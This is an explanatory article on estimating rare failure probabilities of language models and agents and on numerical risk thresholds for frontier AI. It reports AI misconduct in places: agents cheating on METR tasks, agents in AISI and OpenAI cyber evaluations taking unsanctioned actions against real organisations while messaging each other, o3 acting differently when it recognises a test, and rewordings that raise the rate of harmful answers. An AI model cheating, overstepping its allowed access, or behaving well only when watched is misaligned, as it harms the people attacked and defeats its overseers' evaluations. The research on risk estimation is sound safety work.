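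A target of two in 1,000 leaves room for such estimates, but the hospitals' strictest limit leaves almost none. If doctors used the agent outside its operating domain on only one request in a billion, and the hospitals made the same worst-case assumption, the term for out-of-domain use would alone be about 365 times the limit. To reduce that term, the hospitals would have to show either that such requests are far rarer or that the agent usually handles them safely, but they have no representative sample of these requests on which to test the agent.

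## Estimating rare failures of language models and AI agents

An ordinary test shows only whether a failure happened. But a language model calculates a probability for every possible next *token* (a word or part of a word), so even a response that never appears in a test has a probability. Several groups of researchers have tried to estimate such probabilities without waiting for the failure to occur.

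### Finding inputs that cause a rare output

In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) study a simple version of the problem. They specify how to generate random inputs, choose a target token, and ask how often the model ranks that token above all others. The model always outputs its top-ranked token, so all the randomness comes from the inputs.

The experiments used three small models, with one, two and four layers, and eight kinds of input, such as jumbled Python code and strings of Spanish words. The reference values came from running each model on about 4.3 billion inputs of each kind and counting how often it output each token. The target tokens had probabilities between $10^{-9}$ and $10^{-5}$. Each estimation method could run the model only 65,536 times, so simple counting would usually give zero. The reference values are rough at the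 bottom of the range, since a token with a probability of $10^{-9}$ would appear only about four times in 4.3 billion inputs.

Two of their four methods use *importance sampling*. Instead of drawing inputs from the real distribution $p$, the researchers draw them from another distribution $q$ in which the rare output is common, then weight each result to correct for the change:

$$\Pr_{x \sim p}[M(x) = t] = E_{x \sim q}\left[\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}\,\mathbf{1}[M(x) = t]\right]$$

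Here $M(x)$ is the model's output for input $x$, $t$ is the target token, and the last factor is 1 if the model outputs the target and 0 otherwise. Suppose a rare abbreviation sometimes makes the hospital agent order an overdose. If testers use messages with this abbreviation 10,000 times as often as doctors do, each resulting overdose counts as one ten-thousandth of an overdose. This weighting keeps the average correct, and the testers see failures much sooner.

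The hard part is finding a good $q$. One method calculates how much each token in the input raises the target's score, and makes the tokens that raise it more common, treating each position separately. The other takes a random walk through complete inputs, changing one token at a time and favouring changes that raise the score, so it can find tokens that raise the score only in combination.

The remaining two methods record the model's *activations*, the numbers it computes internally, on ordinary inputs and extrapolate from them, without searching for an input that causes the output. The better of the two splits each set of activations into two uncorrelated parts, then combines the first part from one input with the second part from another. With $n$ inputs, this gives $n^2$ artificial examples. The simpler method assumes that the gap between the target's score and the highest score follows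 a normal distribution.

Both kinds of importance sampling beat the extrapolation methods, and the normal distribution was barely better than guessing the same probability for every token. The random walk did best on the larger models, probably because combinations of tokens matter more in them.

Wu and Hilton still see a use for extrapolation. They imagine a model that computes a cryptographic hash, which scrambles its input so that nobody can find an input for a chosen output. Importance sampling would find no examples of that output and estimate its probability as zero, even though the probability is easy to estimate by treating the output as random. Importance sampling could have the same difficulty with a language model whose failure depends on a very specific trigger.

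Estimates of zero also make it hard to compare methods. For a true probability $p$ and an estimate $q$, Wu and Hilton score the error as

$$\frac{p}{q} - \ln\frac{p}{q} - 1$$

An estimate ten times too low scores 6.7 and one ten times too high scores 1.4, but the score for an estimate of zero is undefined. They therefore adjusted each method's estimates with a fitted curve. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) objects that fitting this curve requires the true probabilities, which developers wouldn't have in practice.

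They propose a score that remains finite at zero and a method that approaches the rare event in stages. If six stages each have a one in ten chance of following from the previous one, the final event has a probability of one in a million. This method was generally less biased than using artificial examples. But artificial examples scored better when underestimates were penalized heavily, because they tended to produce overestimates. The hospitals might prefer overestimates, although nobody has shown that artificial examples would also produce them for the hospitals' agent.

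### Rare responses to one request

Most chatbots choose their tokens partly at random, so the same message can produce different answers. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, sent 313 harmful requests to five models trained to refuse them. When Llama-3.1-8B always chose its most likely next token, it gave harmful answers to 1.6 percent of the requests. When it chose tokens at random and answered each request 10,000 times, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74 percent of the requests.

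To estimate these probabilities with fewer samples, Angell and colleagues make a less safe version of the model by adding a fixed set of numbers to its activations. They collect answers from this version and weight them by how likely the original model was to produce each one. Their estimates generally agreed with those from brute-force sampling and required 10 to 20 times fewer answers. The method requires access to the model's weights, so an outside auditor couldn't use it on a model that a company offers only through an interface.

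In *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) instead change the model's weights, training a copy to produce the rare event while penalising it for departing too far from the original. They tested more than 300 events on GPT-2 Small and a version of Gemma-2 with about 2.6 billion parameters. Most of the events were simple, such as a particular token appearing somewhere in the output, because the researchers could calculate reliable reference values for them.

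Some events had probabilities as low as $10^{-9}$. Simple sampling would need about $10^{11}$ outputs to estimate such a probability to within 10 percent. For single-token events between $10^{-9}$ and $10^{-7}$, the new method was on average more than 800 times as efficient as simple sampling, counting the training of the copy. With 128 samples from GPT-2, the 95th-percentile error for events below $10^{-7}$ averaged 1.2 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 16.

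Any importance sampling estimate can be too low, because the altered model may produce only some forms of the failure. Suppose the hospital agent misplaces a decimal point with probability $10^{-6}$ and misreads a unit with probability $9 \times 10^{-6}$. If the altered agent produces only decimal errors, the estimate will be about $10^{-6}$, a tenth of the true total, and nothing in the sample will reveal the omission. Yang and colleagues warn that if some forms never appear, the usual checks can look good while the real error is arbitrarily large.

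Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, estimate the probability of a rare failure without altering the model. They generate many responses at once and pause at intervals to sort the unfinished ones by how likely they seem to lead to the failure. They copy rare, promising responses and drop some of the common ones. Each response carries a weight, and the copies share the weight of the originals, so the estimate is correct on average however well the sorting works.

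In one test, the true probability that a small model would write a toxic story was about $1.2 \times 10^{-5}$. Over 40 runs, the best versions of the method gave averages within 5 percent of this. But the reported spread between runs was about $2 \times 10^{-5}$, larger than the average estimate, so a developer's estimate from a single run could be badly wrong.

*Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) uses another method, in which a program repeatedly makes small changes to whole responses. When Yang and colleagues tried this method on their own events, it found no examples of any event with a probability below about $10^{-5}$.

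The hospitals' strictest limit, $2.7 \times 10^{-12}$ events per request, is about 370 times lower than the probability of the rarest event in these tests. It also applies to patients' deaths, which are much harder to recognise in a model's output than a particular word.

### Forecasting the worst request

Developers also need to know how a model will behave when it receives far more requests than they tested. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) estimates this from each request's *elicitation probability*, the chance that a random answer to it shows the unwanted behaviour. Even if a thousand test requests produce no failures, some will have been more likely to produce one than others.

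Let $Q(n)$ be the elicitation probability that only one request in $n$ exceeds. Jones and colleagues assume that, for the riskiest requests,

$$-\ln Q(n) = C\,n^{-k}$$

They estimate $C$ and $k$ from the ten highest probabilities in the test, then calculate $Q(n)$ for a larger $n$. The formula comes from *extreme value theory*, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample.

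Suppose the hospitals measure the chance that the agent will order an overdose in response to each of 1,000 messages. One message in 100 has a chance above one in a million, and one in 1,000 has a chance above one in 100,000. The formula then predicts:

| Number of messages | Chance of an overdose from the worst one |
|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 1,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
| 100,000 | 1 in 3,000 |
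| 10 million | 1 in 260 |

The agent receives 10 million messages a day, so by this forecast it would receive a message roughly that dangerous on a typical day. The forecast is sensitive to small errors. If the second measurement had been 2 in 100,000, the last row would be about 1 in 60.

Jones and colleagues tested the method on Anthropic's Claude models with requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used samples of 100 to 1,000 requests to forecast the worst of 10,000 to 90,000. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72 percent of the time, but the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of 50. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the other 28 percent must have missed by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average. A simpler method, which fitted a curve to all the requests instead of only the riskiest,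 had an average error of 2.4 orders of magnitude. It also underestimated the true value 72 percent of the time, compared with 34 percent for the main method.

Most of these tests calculated the probability of one particular harmful sentence, because that took little computation. A model can give the same information in many other words, so the probability that it gives some harmful answer is higher. In a smaller experiment that sampled complete answers and searched them for a keyword, the method correctly predicted in 75 percent of cases whether the worst request would succeed more than half the time.

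Angell and colleagues combined this kind of forecast with their own estimates for whole answers. They had another model reword 309 harmful requests 25 times each, then used 30 percent of the results to predict the worst cases among the rest. The predictions were accurate, but if the researchers assigned each rewording to a group individually, nearly every request in the second group had a close variant in the first.

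*Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) proposes training models so that their rare failures become easier to forecast. Its tests include a game in which a model has to keep a password secret. The training might help with behaviours that developers already have a risk score for, but it wouldn't identify which behaviours need one.

### Only failures that someone has described

To use any of these methods, people must first decide which outputs count as a failure. Wu and Hilton choose a token, Angell and colleagues use a second model as a judge, and Yang and colleagues write a rule that gives a yes or no for every output. The methods can therefore estimate the probability of a hazard that people have already listed, but they can't identify new hazards.

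A broad description can still cover causes that nobody has thought of. If the hospitals define the failure as any order whose dose differs from the one a pharmacist would calculate from the patient's record, the estimate could include the doses the agent halves when notes come from one make of scanner. Yang and colleagues point out that their search may also reveal how a model reaches the specified failure, so it might help the hospitals trace the error to the scanner.

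This would work only if the test messages included notes from that scanner, the judge recognised a halved dose, and the altered agent produced halved doses. If its developers had altered it using examples of overdoses, they would have little reason to expect it to produce halved doses.

The Good-Turing estimate has the opposite strengths, since it covers kinds of failure that nobody described beforehand but can't reach such low probabilities.

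The hospitals would also have to turn these results into a rate per request by averaging the estimates for individual messages, weighted by how often doctors send each one. Knowing that a message has a one-in-a-million chance of causing an overdose isn't enough to calculate that rate if nobody knows whether doctors send it daily or never.

### What counts as a failure

The number of failures can change enormously with the definition. In *ERRORQUAKE* (2026), a language model rates the severity of other models' errors. For Mistral-Small-4-119B, the expected number of errors per million queries is:

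| Minimum severity | Errors per million queries |
|---|---|
| 1.5 | 154,693 |
| 2.5 | 17,272 |
| 3.0 | 5,507 |
| 4.0 | 250 |

The last figure, 250 per million, is much less certain than it looks because it comes from a single answer out of about 4,000 rated. Another Mistral model has an observed rate of zero at the same severity, but a model with no such errors in 4,000 answers could still have a true rate of up to about 750 per million.

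*Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) calculates the expected number of failures separately for each definition of failure, by multiplying the number of queries by the failure rate under that definition. This is good practice because readers can then see how much of a difference between two models depends on the definition chosen.

Liu and colleagues estimated the probability of very toxic stories, then reused the same samples for a broader class of stories that was about seven times as common. Two methods that had concentrated on the original definition gave estimates about 60 percent too low. The weighted method was never more than about 14 percent off for the broader classes, because it had kept sampling from the original model and its responses were still valid evidence under the new definition.

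With agents, people may even disagree about whether a run succeeded. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks in June 2026. It wanted to estimate the model's *50% time horizon*, which is the length of task, measured by how long a human would need, that the model completes half the time. The model's detected rate of cheating was the highest METR had found in any public model tested with the same software. The result depended on how METR scored those attempts, according to R&D World:

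| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon |
|---|---|
| Count it as failure | 11.3 hours |
| Leave it out | 71 hours |
| Count it as success | More than 270 hours |

METR normally counts cheating as failure. Excluding cheating attempts instead removed the data for several of the longest tasks, and the 95 percent interval ran from 13 to 11,400 hours, or more than five years of full-time work at the upper end. METR did not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement.

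A time horizon measures ability, but the same problem affects safety targets. Suppose the hospital agent orders the correct dose of gentamicin without waiting for the required blood result. The agent succeeded if the hospitals count wrong doses, but failed if they count broken safety rules. The missing blood result matters because the next patient treated this way might have failing kidneys. The hospitals have to define failure before they see the results, because otherwise they can pick the definition that lets the agent pass.

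### An interval from 122 agent runs

Figures from AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, show how much a small number of agent runs can establish. In July 2026, AISI ran agents 122 times in a cybersecurity evaluation, and in ten of those runs an agent took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations on the internet. AISI's technical report, quoted in Willison (2026), says that the attempts failed and that AISI knows of no real-world harm.

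The observed rate is $\hat p = 10/122$, or 8.2 percent. For a proportion based on $n$ independent runs, one common 95 percent interval is the Wilson interval, with $z = 1.96$:

$$\frac{\hat p + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \dfrac{z^2}{n}}$$

This gives a range of 4.5 to 14.4 percent. If only actual harm counts as a failure, none of the 122 runs failed, and the zero-failure bound gives an upper limit of about 2.5 percent.

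The interval combines results from different models. Scientific American reports that the runs involved seven models and that Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 unsanctioned actions. GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run, so Mythos 5 accounts for nine of the ten runs with unsanctioned actions. If each model had about 17 runs, the rate for Mythos 5 would be about 53 percent, with an interval from 31 to 74 percent. The five models with no unsanctioned actions would have had about 87 runs in total, so the upper limit on their combined rate would be about 3.4 percent. On these assumptions, the overall rate of 8.2 percent is far too low for Mythos 5 and too high for those five models.

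The runs may not have been independent either. Some agents left material online that later agents could have reused, so one failure could have made another more likely.

Even a precise rate from this evaluation wouldn't predict how often the models do such things in ordinary use. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access, disabled GPT-5.6 Sol's safeguards against cyber misuse, and set them a task that involved attacking computers. If $C$ stands for these conditions, the rate in ordinary use is

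$$P(\text{failure}) = P(\text{failure} \mid C)\,P(C) + P(\text{failure} \mid \text{not } C)\,P(\text{not } C)$$

The evaluation provides evidence only about $P(\text{failure} \mid C)$. If one ordinary task in a million resembled the evaluation, the first term would be about $8 \times 10^{-8}$, but the second could be much larger or smaller. The 8.2 percent failure rate isn't a safe upper limit, because some users may give agents even more freedom for much longer. The evaluation shows that these failures are possible, which is a good reason to add them to a list of hazards.

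### Models that recognise tests

A model may behave differently if it recognises a test. In September 2025, researchers from OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, published *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*. They had trained OpenAI's o3 model to avoid covert actions, such as secretly withholding relevant information. In their tests, the rate of these actions fell from 13 percent to 0.4 percent. But the trained model also mentioned more often in its written reasoning that it might be in a test. When the researchers altered this reasoning, they found that awareness of a test reduced covert actions and unawareness increased them.

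Suppose the hospital agent recognises 99 percent of the test requests as tests and never fails on those. A million tests without a failure then provide only as much evidence as 10,000 unrecognised ones, the same reduction as with a judge that misses 99 percent of failures. The share of recognised tests may be harder to estimate than a judge's error rate, because a model can recognise a test without mentioning it. If the agent recognises every test, the results provide no information about its behaviour with patients.

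The bias can also go the other way. An agent that mistakes a real company for part of an exercise might attack it, though it would not have done so if it had known the company was real.

The hospitals could reduce the problem by replaying real requests in a copy of their ordinary software. Wu and Hilton instead suggest generating inputs so varied that any input the model might meet in real use has at least a tiny probability. Their methods could then estimate whether the model would ever do something catastrophic, even if it behaves well in tests it can recognise. The definition of a catastrophe would have to be strict enough that the model couldn't meet it by accident. So far, they have tried these methods only on single tokens from small models.

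### Users who search for failures

An average failure rate can understate the risk from users who look for failures. Someone who wants a harmful answer can ask repeatedly. If each attempt has a one in 10,000 chance of success, 10,000 independent attempts have a 63 percent chance of at least one success.

Rewording a harmful request can raise the chance of a harmful answer much more than repeating it. In one of Angell and colleagues' examples, a request for ways to demean people because of their gender had an estimated chance of $5 \times 10^{-12}$ of getting a harmful answer from the model Phi-4. The most effective of 25 rewordings had an estimated chance of $1.5 \times 10^{-3}$. A user would need about 200 billion attempts on average with the first wording and fewer than 700 with the second. The first estimate is far too low to check with 10,000 ordinary samples, but the researchers used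 ordinary sampling to confirm that the rewordings with the highest estimates produced harmful answers sooner.

These rewordings weren't even designed to defeat the model's safeguards. Jones and colleagues assume that future requests come from the same source as the test requests, and they say they haven't studied attackers who adapt. An attacker who learns from each refusal could soon send requests unlike any in the test.

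Developers can use the forecasts to plan their own searches for failures. Jones and colleagues compared an expensive model that writes effective attacks with a cheaper one that can write many more for the same money. Using the forecasts, they picked the better model 63 percent of the time, and 79 percent of the time when the results differed by more than a factor of 100. Developers can fix any failure a search finds, but they can't use a search that finds none to set an upper limit on the failure rate, because a more persistent attacker may still succeed.

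### Copies that fail together

The estimation methods in this section apply to one response or one run at a time. The hospitals also need to know how often several copies of the agent will fail together, because two deaths from the same fault belong in a stricter severity class than one death.

Copies of a model share the same weights, so an input that misleads one is likely to mislead the others. Agents can also influence each other. In July 2026, agents in an OpenAI cybersecurity evaluation attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR investigated and reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had taken part. OpenAI had intended to keep the agents isolated, but they had been exchanging messages.

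If the 1,200 agents had acted independently, this would be very precise evidence. The observed rate is 58 percent, and the 95 percent interval would run from about 55.5 to 61 percent. To allow for agents that influence each other, statisticians can calculate an *effective sample size*. If every pair of agents has a correlation of $\rho$, then $n$ agents provide as much information as

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\rho}$$

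independent agents. With a correlation of only 0.1, the 1,200 agents are worth about ten, and the interval widens to between 30 and 82 percent. With a correlation of 0.5, they are worth two. Nobody can estimate the correlation reliably from one incident, and a second evaluation might end with no attack at all or with nearly every agent taking part.

If the hospitals ran a million copies of their agent in parallel and the copies had a correlation of just 0.001, the same formula implies that they would provide about as much evidence as 1,000 independent copies. Adding another million would make almost no difference, but a new test with different drug tables, patient records and software could reveal a fault that none of the earlier copies had triggered.

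## Numerical risk limits for frontier AI

The hospitals can set a limit on injuries because they know what their agent is for. A company that builds *frontier AI*, meaning the most capable general-purpose models, often doesn't know what its customers will do with a model. Most of these companies set limits on a model's abilities instead of on the harm it causes.

### Capability thresholds

A *capability threshold* is a level of ability that triggers safeguards. The hospitals could, for example, require a second pharmacist to check every order once the agent can manage a whole course of treatment without help. They could test for that ability in a few days, but they couldn't learn from the result how many patients the agent would injure, with or without the second pharmacist.

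Sixteen developers signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a 2024 summit in Seoul, according to *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026). They promised to set thresholds at which a severe risk would be "intolerable" unless adequately reduced. The thresholds can be based on capabilities, risk estimates or other factors, and most companies chose capabilities. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) cites a count by METR in which nine of twelve published policies contained capability thresholds.

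They also compare what three companies' policies say about cyberattacks:

| Policy | Threshold for cyberattacks |
|---|---|
| OpenAI, "High" (April 2025) | The model removes bottlenecks to larger operations, for example by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets |
| OpenAI, "Critical" (April 2025) | The model can, for example, find unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems and build working attacks on them without human help |
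| Google DeepMind (September 2025) | The model gives enough help with high-impact attacks to cause additional expected harm "at severe scale" |
| Anthropic (February 2026) | None, although the company still tests for these abilities |

None of these thresholds contains a probability or an amount of harm. Google DeepMind's comes closest to a limit on risk, but it has no figure for "severe". OpenAI's thresholds describe what a model can do, so one model could cross OpenAI's "High" threshold without crossing Google DeepMind's, as Anterola and colleagues point out.

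Harm depends on who uses a model as well as on what the model can do. Anterola and colleagues multiply their estimate of harm by a factor for the type of release. The factor is 1 for a model that the public can use through an interface, less for restricted access, and possibly more for a model that anyone can download and alter. Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) conclude in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* that a capability score is an input to a risk estimate and can't replace one.

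Ziosi and colleagues add that capability thresholds show that harm is possible but often omit its likelihood, which makes it hard to justify how strong the safeguards should be. They also suit some risks poorly. For example, a test of a model's abilities may provide no information about whether its use will violate people's fundamental rights.

### The case for limits on risk

A company could state how much risk is too much. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, call such a limit a *risk threshold*. One of their examples limits how many percentage points an AI system may add to the likelihood that cybercriminals cause a given amount of economic damage.

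The main argument from proponents of numerical risk limits is that such a limit concerns the harm itself, which is what the public cares about. It can also use the same unit for different dangers, whereas a company that sets one capability threshold for biology and another for hacking might accept ten times as many expected deaths from one as from the other without noticing. Setting the limit in advance also makes it harder for a company to decide that whatever risk a finished model poses is acceptable. The limit leaves companies free to find better or cheaper safeguards, which is useful while the technology is changing quickly.

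The main argument against risk thresholds is that nobody can estimate these risks reliably. There have been few incidents to learn from, and the relevant knowledge is scattered. Developers know what their models can do, while governments know more about terrorists and weak points in society. A limit also creates an incentive to give low estimates. To make the estimates harder to manipulate, Koessler and colleagues suggest asking different people to assess different stages of a biological attack, from the idea to the release, so that no single assessor controls the overall estimate.

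Koessler and colleagues therefore recommend that companies set risk thresholds, use them to help choose capability thresholds, and then rely mainly on the capability thresholds when deciding whether to release a model. A company could also compare a model's estimated risk with the risk threshold directly, as long as the result informs the decision but doesn't determine it by itself. For example, exceeding the risk threshold might oblige the company to notify its board or a regulator, who could have a veto, or to pay for further tests by outsiders.

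Koessler and colleagues would let a company keep a capability threshold that its own risk estimate contradicts, if it has good reasons to distrust the estimate. This is a reasonable response to poor estimates, but it gives companies considerable freedom, and a company under commercial pressure will easily find such reasons. The risk limit would have more force if a regulator had to approve those reasons, and Koessler and colleagues consider regulators the most legitimate bodies to set risk thresholds.

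### Choosing the number

Anyone setting a numerical limit must first decide which harms it covers. American rocket launch regulators once had separate limits of 30 in a million each for explosive debris, toxic releases and blast. They replaced these with a single limit of 100 in a million, close to the sum of the three. Similarly, a limit on deaths from AI-assisted cyberattacks should be stricter than a limit on deaths from all uses of AI.

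The period a limit covers matters too. A limit on harm within 12 months of release would fit a company's yearly planning, but it would miss harm from a biological weapon that took three years to develop. Koessler and colleagues also want a rule about which causes of harm count. The rule could include harm by criminals who use a model and exclude harm to workers who lose their jobs to it.

Limits in other industries vary too widely to settle how strict the limit for AI should be. Koessler and colleagues cite a survey of limits on accidents that kill 1,000 people. British rules for transporting dangerous substances allow a yearly probability of $10^{-6}$, while Swiss rules for fixed installations and tunnels require $10^{-11}$, 100,000 times stricter.

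Regulators could instead weigh the harm against the benefits. Maritime regulators used aviation to work out how much benefit to society should justify the risk of one death, and measured that benefit by companies' revenue. For AI, revenue would leave out much of the value of a scientific discovery that anyone can use.

### Marginal risk and moving baselines

Many developers ask only how much risk a new model adds, which they call its *marginal risk*. This makes sense for dangers that existed before AI, such as criminals breaking into computers. Koessler and colleagues would state the increase in absolute terms, because 5 percent more deaths from heart attacks is far worse than 5 percent more deaths from sharks.

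Whether a new model meets a relative risk limit depends on the baseline. Ziosi and colleagues find that developers compare new models with human performance, an earlier state of the world, their own previous model or competitors' models. They warn that a moving baseline can hide a steady rise in total risk. If a company accepts any model that is no more than 10 percent riskier than the one before, the risk could be 2.6 times as high after ten releases, even though every model passed.

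Comparisons with competitors can have the same effect even if each company is careful about its own models. If two companies each accept slightly more risk than the other's latest model poses, the risk they accept can keep rising. Koessler and colleagues describe a related problem with forecasts. If a company includes competitors' expected models in its baseline, it may behave recklessly partly because it expects its competitors to.

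French railways also compare a new system with an existing one, but the old railway has a safety record that doesn't change when the new one opens. AI developers could fix their baseline to a particular year, but the comparison would get harder over time because nobody can observe what today's crime would be like without AI.

### How to build a quantified risk model

Researchers at SaferAI, a nonprofit that works on AI risk management, have tried to estimate marginal risk in dollars. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025), written with co-authors from universities and industry, models nine kinds of cyberattack. The companion paper, *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), is intended to extend the method to other dangers, including weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control over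 AI.

The method has six steps:

1. The researchers choose scenarios by combining types of attacker, target and method. They keep those that are realistic, have often happened before, and would probably change if attackers used AI.
2. They split each scenario into the number of attackers, the attacks each makes per year, the chance that an attack succeeds and the damage if it does. They split the chance of success further into the steps of the attack.
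3. They estimate all these quantities for a world where AI gives attackers no significant help.
4. They choose benchmarks, which are standard sets of test tasks, to represent an AI system's abilities.
5. Experts estimate how each quantity would change if attackers had an AI system that could solve tasks up to a given difficulty.
6. A computer repeatedly draws values from the experts' ranges and multiplies them, which gives a distribution for the yearly damage.

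For a given scenario, each draw gives

$$\text{yearly damage} = N \times A \times P \times D$$

where $N$ is the number of attackers, $A$ is the number of attacks each makes per year, $P$ is the chance of success and $D$ is the damage per success. An attack succeeds only if every step does, so $P$ is the product of the steps' probabilities. Each probability assumes that the previous step succeeded.

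Murray and colleagues used two benchmarks. Cybench has 40 hacking puzzles, which they ranked by how long the fastest human team took. BountyBench has 40 real software flaws that a model must find, exploit or repair. The researchers rejected many other benchmarks, often because these consisted of multiple-choice questions, which a model could answer without being able to break into anything. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) lists one with more than 2,000 such questions.

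No data link benchmark scores to the success of real attacks, so the method depends on expert judgment. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025), an earlier pilot, notes that the American nuclear regulator also asks experts when it lacks data.

Murray and colleagues approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part. For each quantity, an expert gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the truth lay between those two values. The experts then discussed their answers online and revised them. Each scenario required 50 estimates from each person, so the researchers used human experts for only one of the nine scenarios. For the other eight, they had a language model play five different experts, and one human expert checked the results for implausible values.

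### A ransomware model in numbers

The scenario with human experts concerns ransomware attacks on firms with 75 to 250 employees. The attackers break in through a flaw in a public web application, copy confidential files, encrypt the originals and demand money. Without AI, Murray and colleagues assume that ten criminal groups each make 200 attacks a year. Each attack has a 6.4 percent chance of success, and a successful one costs the victim about \$0.8 million. The yearly damage is then

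$$10 \times 200 \times 0.064 \times \$0.8\text{ million} \approx \$102\text{ million}$$

The 6.4 percent comes from separate estimates for each step. The attackers have a 65 percent chance (plausibly 50 to 80) of moving through the firm's network. They have a 90 percent chance each of collecting the files and of controlling their software from outside, and an 80 percent chance of encrypting the data and blocking its recovery. The chance that they complete all four steps is 42 percent. The remaining steps, such as breaking in and gaining an administrator's powers, must therefore have a combined chance of about 15 percent.

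About 30 percent of victims pay a ransom, which averages \$550,000, so the expected ransom per successful attack is \$165,000. Recovery costs another \$650,000. The \$550,000 average is uncertain because the researchers derived it from a survey's average of \$106,000, which they treated as a median and scaled up using an earlier survey's ratio of mean to median. If \$106,000 was already the mean, the total cost per attack would fall by only about 16 percent, because most of the cost is recovery.

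The researchers also checked whether the result was plausible. Their figures imply that each ten-person group collects \$2.1 million in ransoms a year, or \$210,000 per member before costs. If all the roughly 3,000 people in this trade earned the same, ransoms worldwide would total about \$600 million. The analysis company Chainalysis reported \$813 million for 2024. This supports the estimated total but not the separate estimates of the number of attacks and their chance of success, because twice as many attacks with half the chance of success would give the same total.

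The researchers then estimated what would change if attackers had unrestricted use of the best AI systems of October 2025. The simulated experts' answers included:

| Quantity | 5th percentile | Most likely | 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of criminal groups | 3.7 | 12 | 58 |
| Chance of breaking in | 18% | 66% | 93% |
| Chance of running the malicious program | 10% | 61% | 92% |
| Chance of gaining higher privileges | 18% | 76% | 95% |
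| Recovery cost | \$0.28 million | \$0.70 million | \$1.84 million |

As a rough guide, multiplying the most likely values for all the steps gives about an 11 percent chance of success, up from 6.4 percent. Murray and colleagues explain that this method is statistically unsound, so they sample from the whole ranges instead.

Those ranges are very wide. If the errors in the separate estimates were independent, the 95th percentile for yearly damage would be very roughly 100 times the 5th. Human experts were even less certain about this scenario, and their estimates of the increase in damage were much larger, in places by more than a factor of ten. A few extreme possibilities raised their average so much that it lay above the middle half of their distribution.

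A regulator could use such a model to set a capability threshold, as Koessler and colleagues recommend. Suppose the regulator allows AI to add at most \$50 million a year to the damage from this kind of attack, and the number of attacks stays at 2,000. Each additional percentage point of success means 20 more successful attacks, which cost about \$16 million, so the chance of success could rise by about three points, to 9.5 percent. The threshold would be the hardest benchmark task that an AI system could solve without experts expecting the chance of success to exceed 9.5 percent. If the rough figure of 11 percent is right, the best systems of October 2025 would already be over the threshold.

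### Objections to the models

A total can include only the scenarios someone has modelled. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't cover entirely new kinds of attack, and that covering more of the known kinds would take many more models. The ransomware scenario's \$102 million is about 0.02 percent of the \$500 billion that Anterola and colleagues cite as a rough estimate of yearly cybercrime damage worldwide.

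An incomplete model can still justify rejecting a system. If the listed scenarios already exceed the risk limit, adding the missing ones can only raise the total. This holds only if the risk from the listed scenarios isn't overestimated. Murray and colleagues' estimates may be too high, because they assume that criminals can get around every safeguard on an AI system and don't model how defenders might respond with AI of their own. A total below the limit is much weaker evidence that a system is safe enough, since nobody knows how much risk the missing scenarios would add.

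Experts also disagree widely, and some of their answers are hard to explain. One expert's value for an attack with AI was a third of their value without it. Another gave the same estimate whether the AI system could solve only the easiest task or all of them. Murray and colleagues reply that publishing numbers lets experts see exactly where they disagree. This seems right, because two people who both call a risk "moderate" may disagree by a factor of 100 without finding out.

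A sceptic could ask why the experts don't estimate the total chance of success directly, since multiplying the estimates for each step compounds small errors. If experts overestimate the chance of each of nine steps by 10 percent, the total is about 2.4 times too high. Some links between the benchmarks and the steps are also weak. For example, the researchers base the chance that a victim pays on Cybench because good encryption might help the criminals negotiate, but they admit that neither benchmark is ideal for this.

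The best defense of splitting the estimate into parts is that it shows where the uncertainty lies. When Murray and colleagues compared simulated experts with human experts, the two groups' probabilities for the steps differed by less than 6 percent on average. Their large disagreement about the total came from quantities without an upper limit, such as the number of attackers. Asking only for the total would not have revealed this. But this doesn't show that the split estimate is more accurate. To test that, researchers could ask another group of experts for the total directly and compare both answers with later losses.

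The models can also produce precise results that mean little. In two of the nine scenarios, the best AI systems of 2025 appeared to reduce the damage. The simulated experts had suggested that AI might slow skilled attackers down, but part of the reduction arose because their ranges were narrower than the baseline's, which removed some very high values and lowered the average. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions and present them as a starting point for criticism. Koessler and colleagues worry that a company could use an elaborate calculation to make a convenient answer look plausible.

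The models' most serious limitation for a maximum-probability target is that they estimate average damage. As with the hospital agent's injuries, the same average could come from small losses every year or from a rare disaster. Murray and colleagues recognise that decision-makers may prefer the probability that damage exceeds a given amount. Estimating that probability would require separate work on extreme events, about which experts have the least evidence.

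### What the rules require

The EU's AI Act treats a general-purpose model as posing *systemic risk*, meaning large-scale risk, if its developer used more than $10^{25}$ arithmetic operations to train it. Koessler and colleagues consider such thresholds useful only as a first filter, because training computation is an even rougher guide to harm than a model's abilities are.

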